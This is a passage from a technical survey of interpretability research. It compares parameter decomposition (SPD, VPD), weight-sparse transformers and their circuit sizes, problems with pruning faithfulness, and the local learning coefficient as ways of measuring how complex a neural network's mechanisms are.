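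The two methods give different results for the network with 50 neurons. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found a single component of rank 50. The three researchers, all of whom had worked on APD, now think its result was wrong because k was poorly chosen. They had not been sure beforehand which result was right, and SPD's result moves towards APD's when its penalty on causal importance is too high. Toy networks are therefore a weaker check than they seem, since even the people who built this one needed a decomposition to identify its mechanisms.

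### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to extend the approach to a whole language model. The two main changes are an adversary that chooses which subcomponents to turn down and a penalty on subcomponents that the network uses too often. VPD aims for parameter faithfulness, minimality, mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity.

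Parameter faithfulness means that the parts add up to the original weights. VPD writes each matrix as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^\top+\Delta ,$$

where subcomponent c reads along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition.

For minimality, a separate network takes the language model's activations as input and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ at each token. Training penalises the sum of $|g_c|^p$, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 so that the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use. Based on its published dimensions, the separate network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. The description length includes the list of important subcomponents but not the network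 that produces it.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the requirement that unimportant subcomponents can go in any combination. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

and the output should stay the same whatever the values of $r_c$. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength. One with importance 0.6 can drop to 60%, and one with importance 0 can disappear. Suppose that one subcomponent raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so VPD has to count both as important.

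The same requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. A decomposition might replace one general subcomponent with a hundred narrow ones, each for a particular context, and mark only one as important at a time. Turning the other 99 back on would make the layer's output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

SPD samples the values of $r_c$ at random, which can miss the worst combinations. VPD uses an adversary that adjusts them by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. An adversary without limits would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise that mostly cancels out, but the adversary could keep all the circuits that happen to push the output one way and remove those that push it the other way. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values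 for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

### The frequency penalty

Simplicity is the hardest of the four aims to define. Restricting subcomponents to rank one is not enough, because a single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes on different inputs. The minimality penalty gives no reason to separate them, since the network would need one or the other just as often as it needs the combined piece. VPD adds a second penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Leaving out the division by the number of tokens, and treating importance as all or nothing, it is

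$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which subcomponent c is important. A subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens contributes about 4,484. Two that are important on 250 tokens each contribute about 3,986 together, so separating the two purposes lowers the penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this form largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. Suppose a sender rounds a subcomponent's weights to b bits each, which causes an error proportional to $2^{-b}$. The error matters only on the s tokens where the subcomponent is important, and the damage on each of them grows as some power n of the error. If the total damage has to stay below ε, then

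$$s\,a\,2^{-nb}<\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b>\frac{1}{n}\log_2 s+\text{constant},$$

where a is a constant. With n = 2, a subcomponent that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit per weight. Multiplying the bits by the number of uses gives a total that grows as $s\log_2 s$.

That last step assumes the sender retransmits a subcomponent every time the network uses it. If the sender transmitted it once for the whole dataset, its length would grow only as $\log_2 s$, and splitting it in two would usually add bits. The argument therefore suits someone who studies one input at a time better than someone who wants to learn the whole dictionary.

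### Clustering by description length

Because a mechanism may span several matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents into larger components. They look for the grouping that minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where k is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the total rank of group i, and $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which at least one of its members is important. This is APD's formula added up over a dataset. The first term is for a receiver who already has the dictionary and needs only the names of the active groups. The second is for a receiver who sees one input in isolation and needs the matrices themselves.

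The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs, usually choosing among those that shorten the description most. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped helping. For two rank-one components that the network uses equally often, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

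where q is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 1,000 groups and α = 5, the two merge if they coincide more than about half the time. With α = 20, they have to coincide about 80% of the time.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found that single subcomponents usually made sense without them. The clustering also misses parts that work together across positions in a text, since it counts only co-occurrences at the same token.

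### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at any one token.

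Naming the 205 subcomponents important at one token, out of 9,972, takes about 2,700 bits. Each subcomponent consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so these 205 contain at most 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. All 9,972 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may not be fewer than in the matrices they replace. VPD therefore shortens the description of how the model processes one token, but not necessarily that of the whole model.

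This shorter account also loses accuracy. The table gives the model's average prediction loss with different sets of subcomponents. The last column shows the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
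| Less important subcomponents turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only its important subcomponents, the model predicts about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for GPT-4 when an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency.

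The decomposition does much worse against a strong adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change, to measure how far the model's predictions moved. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. They don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they expect that a better decomposition could withstand more. They also don't know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single inputs can safely be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

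One of their case studies shows that an explanation can be too short. When a text contains an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A circuit of just 14 subcomponents still predicted the bracket when every other subcomponent was switched off, but it failed completely once an adversary could turn some of the others back on. For the related prediction just after "u", a circuit found with adversarial testing had 162 subcomponents.

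### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer by passing its input through a large set of sparse features. They replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

VPD had an advantage, though, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, some beat VPD. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders that received the original model's activations as input raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

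These transcoders failed when the test differed from their training. They raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. Transcoders trained with such errors did badly when tested without them, raising the loss by 1.6 to 2.2. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all versions of the test. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, so their lower loss is poor evidence that they describe what the layers do. VPD's stability is better evidence, because its subcomponents are pieces of the original matrices and work with the original nonlinear functions.

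### Can people read the pieces?

Many subcomponents respond to recognisable things. One in the second layer's attention responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". A pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix made little difference. Someone studying the heads separately would have to piece this mechanism together from several of them.

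To compare VPD's subcomponents with transcoder features, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several excerpts on which a subcomponent or feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained on the output. This held only after they excluded cases where a subcomponent's importance was below 0.1. They defend the cutoff by arguing that it barely changes the loss (2.95 instead of 2.94). The test uses a model's judgments to measure how coherent the activating inputs are. It doesn't measure whether a person could explain what a subcomponent contributes to the computation.

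The evidence on feature splitting is mixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. (This count uses a different threshold from the 9,972 above.) The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

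They also checked how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, and found 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This second comparison is less convincing, because VPD's parts often have no close match. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between writing directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When two VPD runs differed only in their random seed, the best matches averaged 0.48. The average was 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, well above the 0.01 expected before training but far from agreement. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81.

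VPD therefore seems to find a consistent number of parts across runs, but not the same parts. SAEs trained from different seeds also have this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a decomposition with a short description could help someone understand the network without being the only correct one.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

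If a label correctly describes what a subcomponent does, a person should be able to use the label to change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

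For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens than the manual edit but more across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit in both respects. They describe their example as cherry-picked, because the model has a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit still shows that a person can use a description of the weights to make a predictable change without training examples.

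### Short weights and short computations

A list of active subcomponents doesn't explain how they interact. Their contributions add up within a weight matrix, but the network then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. For example, a neuron might pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. If one subcomponent contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1. Separately, they would give outputs of 3 and 0, so a reader can't predict the result by adding up separate explanations. The length of the list doesn't reflect these interactions, because naming 10 active subcomponents out of 1,000 takes about 100 bits whether they act independently or all feed into the same neuron.

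Bushnaq and colleagues' attribution graphs are also incomplete descriptions of a model's behaviour. They show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A preliminary study suggests that subcomponents interact more simply than they might have, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the study far from definitive.

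They therefore accept that the description length of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation, which includes the nonlinear steps. The frequency penalty corrects one known case in which rank fails to reflect complexity, and they acknowledge there may be others they haven't found. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and consider developing one an open problem.

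## Networks trained with few weights and the size of their circuits

An ordinary network connects nearly everything in one layer to nearly everything in the next, which makes the interactions between its pieces hard to trace. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by training networks to have few connections. They then measure complexity by counting the nodes and edges in a circuit, the set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

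A forum post by one of the researchers who developed this approach, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, which L0 measures in an SAE. Circuit sparsity means most features aren't connected to most other features. Weight sparsity means most of the network's weights are zero, and it guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat the network's own neurons and channels as the features.

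### An early experiment with handwritten digits

In 2020, researchers asked whether sparse networks are easier to interpret. They started with a small classifier of handwritten digits that had 26,432 weights and an accuracy above 95%. They removed all but 2% of the weights, leaving 539, which lowered the accuracy to 90.5%. They then drew everything the network still computed as a graph with 963 points and 1,173 connections, but found it hard to learn anything from the graph.

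The researchers then pruned only the two layers after the first. Each weight in the first layer belongs to one pixel, so a single picture can show hundreds of them. This network kept 95% of its weights and was right 93.5% of the time, and its graph was small enough to draw in one diagram per digit. It had over forty times as many weights as the heavily pruned network but was easier to read. The researchers concluded that the number of weights is probably not the ideal measure of interpretability.

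The method worked badly on convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image. Even after heavy pruning, the graph for a single output had 1,659 points.

### Keeping weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again, because the training algorithm kept computing updates for it. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed at most a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at any point in the network.

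The limit on weights does not apply to a table that records how likely each of the model's 2,048 tokens is to follow each of the others. The table contains about 4.2 million numbers. Gao and colleagues allow it because it has a very simple interpretation and means the rest of the network does not have to memorise common pairs. A reader can understand the table without reading its entries, so here too the count of numbers is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand.

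### Circuit size as a score

A transformer's residual stream is the vector that runs from its input to its output, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Gao and colleagues define a node as a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes, and an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes to one entry makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

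They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch that applies to all prompts and all positions. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, so it can't carry information about the prompt. This is called mean ablation. The network's weights stay as they are, and training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

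$$L_{\text{task}}+c\,k,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, k is the number of nodes switched on, and c is the price of keeping a node. A switch has no gradient, because it is either on or off, so the training algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The last step is a search for the value of k at which the task loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the number of edges in the resulting circuit, averaged over the tasks.

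Comparing circuits at the same loss prevents a circuit from looking simple only because it performs badly. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that predicted code equally well overall. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit and kept the rest of the model, the model did very badly on the task.

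Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in English and mostly confirmed the result. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

### How one circuit closes a string

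A Python string has to close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for matching the quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and they could draw all of it.

The computation starts in the first feed-forward layer, where two neurons respond to an opening quotation mark. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double ones. The other classifies them and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

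An attention head in a later layer then moves this information to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a number at the current position, called the query, with a number at each earlier position, called the key. They copy over a weighted average of other numbers, called values, with the most weight on positions where the key matches the query. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the classifier, and the query is roughly constant, so the head copies the classifier's output from the opening quote to the current position. The model predicts a double quote if the copied number is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

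Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Because longer text dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' practical sense, since the explanation could be used to predict behaviour on inputs outside the original task. But Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

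These two circuits also show a weakness in the score. The quote circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network. The bracket circuit has only 4 edges after some simplification by hand, but its channels have 283 edges in total. The bracket circuit is simpler by circuit size, yet Gao and colleagues are more optimistic that someone could work out the quote circuit without knowing the task beforehand, and they doubt this for the bracket circuit.

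### Capability and cost

Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But the wider model has a longer description, because it takes more bits to specify which weights are nonzero when there are more weights in total. In an efficient code, this takes about 8.1 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. Choosing the model whose weights have the shorter description could therefore mean choosing the one with larger circuits.

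Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

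One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model. At every layer, maps called bridges translated the activations of each model into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, on a task about ending a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

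### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a short explanation that holds for all the text the model processes. Each explanation describes where in a text the weight matters, meaning where setting it to zero changes the model's predictions.

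Their procedure finds the places where removing the weight has the most effect and shows them to a language model. The language model proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which says whether the weight should matter at a given position. For example, one function is true when the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true and compute

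$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. They also compute the same quantity with the weight restored only where f is false, and call it the inverse. A good explanation has a high recovery and a low inverse.

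Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept an explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and f is true at no more than half of all positions. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen.

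| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The version of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the easier test. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the gap between sparse and dense models proportionally wider. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because both come from Drori and share an architecture. Changing the language model that writes the explanations shifts the percentages by up to about 30 points but doesn't change the ranking of the four models.

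Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test, partly because many hardly affect the loss and partly because short functions of nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. They also acknowledge that knowing when a weight matters is different from knowing what it computes.

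One example suggests that edges may be a better unit to count than neurons. A neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, so a reader might label it "detects digits". But the procedure found a separate explanation for each of its nine nonzero input weights, with some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

### Circuits of neurons in ordinary models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026, ICML), Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether small circuits require special training. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense language model, on phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to choose between "have" and "has". Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons were a poor unit for circuits and had used SAE features instead.

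Arora and colleagues trace part of this belief to an unsuitable comparison. A feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier studies built circuits from the entries of that vector, and circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. They closed the rest of the gap with SAE circuits by using a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, which treats every nonlinear step as linear for the given input so that one backward pass gives all the estimates. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. SAE circuits needed about as many features.

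Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover over 80% of the model's preference. That is too many connections for a person to follow, although a person could look up 200 neurons. The edge count is only loosely comparable with the quote circuit's nine edges, because the tasks and models differ and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron again at each position in the text.

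To see whether the neurons made sense, the researchers examined how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

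### Nodes, edges and precision

Pruning a network can leave its circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes, so whether the network is simpler can depend on the measure. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then retrained them to recover accuracy. The circuit for recognising a class of image, such as alligators, had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But the circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned ones. Zhang concludes that the circuits had fewer weights only because the whole network did.

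This raises a doubt about the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report, because they count edges in models that have few edges to begin with. In a replication, Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models, which partly answers the doubt. A network that is sparse for most of its training may also organise its computation differently from one that is pruned after training.

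Neither count measures how much information a weight carries. If a network stored a body of text in one weight, as Abudy and colleagues imagined, that weight would still count as a single edge. Their experiments show a mild form of this. They took small networks that perfectly solved the task of predicting the next symbol in strings of well-matched parentheses, then let a genetic algorithm change the weights but not the connections. With a penalty on description length, the network stayed at 113 bits and its loss on new strings was 0.1% above the best possible. With a penalty on the total size of the weights, a standard way of encouraging sparsity, it grew to 259 bits and its loss was 1.1% above the best possible. Because the connections were fixed, the extra bits were in the values of the weights and biases.

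The objection is weaker in practice because computers store weights with limited precision. At 32 bits per weight, the nine edges of the quote circuit can hold at most 288 bits, far too few to store a body of text. An edge count could still rank two circuits wrongly if one depends on exact weight values and the other doesn't.

Counting nodes also leaves out how much information each activation carries. In the bracket task, one node has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. It counts as one node but needs a longer explanation than a node that is simply on or off. Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Circuits tolerated the restriction better in models with more nonzero weights, which also have larger circuits, so limiting the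 number of connections may lead a network to put more information into each activation.

### Small circuits that the network does not use

Pruning searches through an enormous number of possible circuits for one that performs a task, so it may find one that the network doesn't use. Drori checked for this with a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, in which it had to follow a sentence about a man with the word "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a mechanism for the task.

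Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. Even a clear explanation of the circuit would be wrong about what that node does in the full model.

The circuits could also behave differently from the model on new inputs. In one task, the model had to continue text such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", to match the first name. The two people had opposite genders in all the sentences Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. When the two people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it a probability near zero.

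Drori found that pruning can make circuits look smaller than they are. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Zhang limits the rescaling for the same reason, and found that without the limit, circuits in the most heavily pruned networks look smaller than they should.

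Circuit size also depends on the choice of ablation. Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits, and later regretted it. With averages, the "he" or "she" task takes about 100 nodes instead of 10. Gao and colleagues used averages, so Drori's results don't transfer directly to their circuits. They accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but argue that it is more likely to damage a circuit than to make it look better than it is. In their early experiments, a stricter test that replaced unused activations with values from other text was much harder to pass.

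A circuit can also be real but incomplete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts written like children's stories. In 14 cases, the circuit gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model did. Removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests the network had another way to produce the same answer. Someone who studied only the circuit would wrongly expect the model to fail without it.

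Drori blames the pruning method for these problems and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. Replying to the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested using random or adversarial ablation, as SPD and VPD do, to catch circuits that work only because the removed nodes happen to cancel out. The researcher suspects, but has not checked, that circuits of neurons in ordinary models have this fault too. Drori proposes developing a pruning method that yields faithful circuits, then testing whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

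## The local learning coefficient of attention heads

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how far a network's weights can vary before its performance suffers. It captures the difference between a weight that must be exactly right and one that could take almost any value, which a count of edges treats the same. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions.

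### Volume and code length

Suppose training ends at the weights $w^*$, with loss $L(w^*)$. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, says how fast:

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number that usually matters little. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the permitted excess loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss.

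Suppose a model has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and its excess loss is $w^2$. The excess loss stays below ε as long as w is within $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ of zero, so the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$ instead, it is flatter near zero, so the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects this volume to the two-part code. The sender transmits the weights only precisely enough to land in the low-loss region, which takes $\log_2(\text{total volume}/V(ε))$ bits. With n data points, the best tolerance is about 1/n, because there is too little data to justify a finer one. The table gives the result for n = 1,000,000.

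| Excess loss | LLC | Acceptable values of w | Share of all values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | −0.001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | −0.032 to 0.032 | 1 in 32 | 5 |

In general, the weights take about $\lambda\log_2 n$ bits. Grünwald's formula for sending a frequency, $\tfrac12\log_2 n$, is the case where λ is 1/2.

In a classical statistical model, every parameter matters separately and contributes 1/2, so d parameters have an LLC of d/2. A neural network's LLC is lower than this because some weights have no effect on the loss and others matter only in combination. For example, suppose two weights affect the loss only through their product, and the excess loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$. If either weight is close to zero, the other can take any value. The LLC is still 1/2, as for one weight, but m is now 2, so the logarithm in the formula makes the volume larger. About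 1 in 126 pairs keep the excess loss below one millionth, so the sender needs 7 bits for both weights, compared with 10 for the single weight in the first row.

The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their true distribution exactly. Neither assumption is strictly true for a language model. The code gives the shortest descriptions to the functions that fill the most volume in the network's weight space, so how simple a function is in this sense depends on the architecture.

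### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers cannot measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so they take a random walk. Starting from $w^*$, they add noise to the weights at each step while also moving them towards lower loss and back towards $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big).$$

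The factor nβ sets how strongly the walk is biased towards low loss. The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is $w^2$ and we ignore the pull towards $w^*$, the walk visits each w in proportion to $e^{-n\beta w^2}$. The average excess loss is then $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the result is 1/4.

The formula for the estimate assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, but researchers often apply it in the middle of training, when $w^*$ probably isn't one. If some neighbouring weights have a lower loss, the estimate is too low. The theory behind the random walk also requires conditions, such as long walks with shrinking steps, that practical estimates don't meet. For the Pythia language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used four walks of 100 or 200 steps each, and one estimate for the largest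 model still took about 3.5 hours on an H200 chip. The result also changes with β, although in theory it shouldn't. The one value of β with a theoretical justification was too small to give stable estimates.

Researchers know the true local learning coefficient (LLC) only for a few kinds of network, mainly deep linear networks. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) do not vouch for the LLC values they estimate for transformers, but they have some confidence that a head with a higher estimate has a higher true LLC.

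### Attention heads during training

An LLC for a whole network doesn't distinguish between its parts. Wang and colleagues refine it in two ways. They measure one attention head by letting only that head's weights vary and holding the rest of the network fixed. They measure how much information a head holds about one kind of text by computing the loss on that text instead of the training data.

Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They first used established methods to sort the heads by behaviour. Some heads consistently attend to the previous token or to the current one. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, they help predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Wang and colleagues called the remaining heads multigram heads, because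 removing them mostly damages the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them.

The curves of each head's LLC over training started out similar and then diverged, with heads of the same type having curves of similar height and shape. A standard clustering algorithm that was given the curves but not the types produced groups that matched the types. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower LLC tended to follow a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets.

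This is fairly good evidence that a head's LLC tracks the length of an account of what the head does. The evidence comes mainly from one very small model, though Wang and colleagues include some analysis of other training runs. They also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the values at the end of training alone, so someone without saved copies of the model from earlier in training would learn less from the measure.

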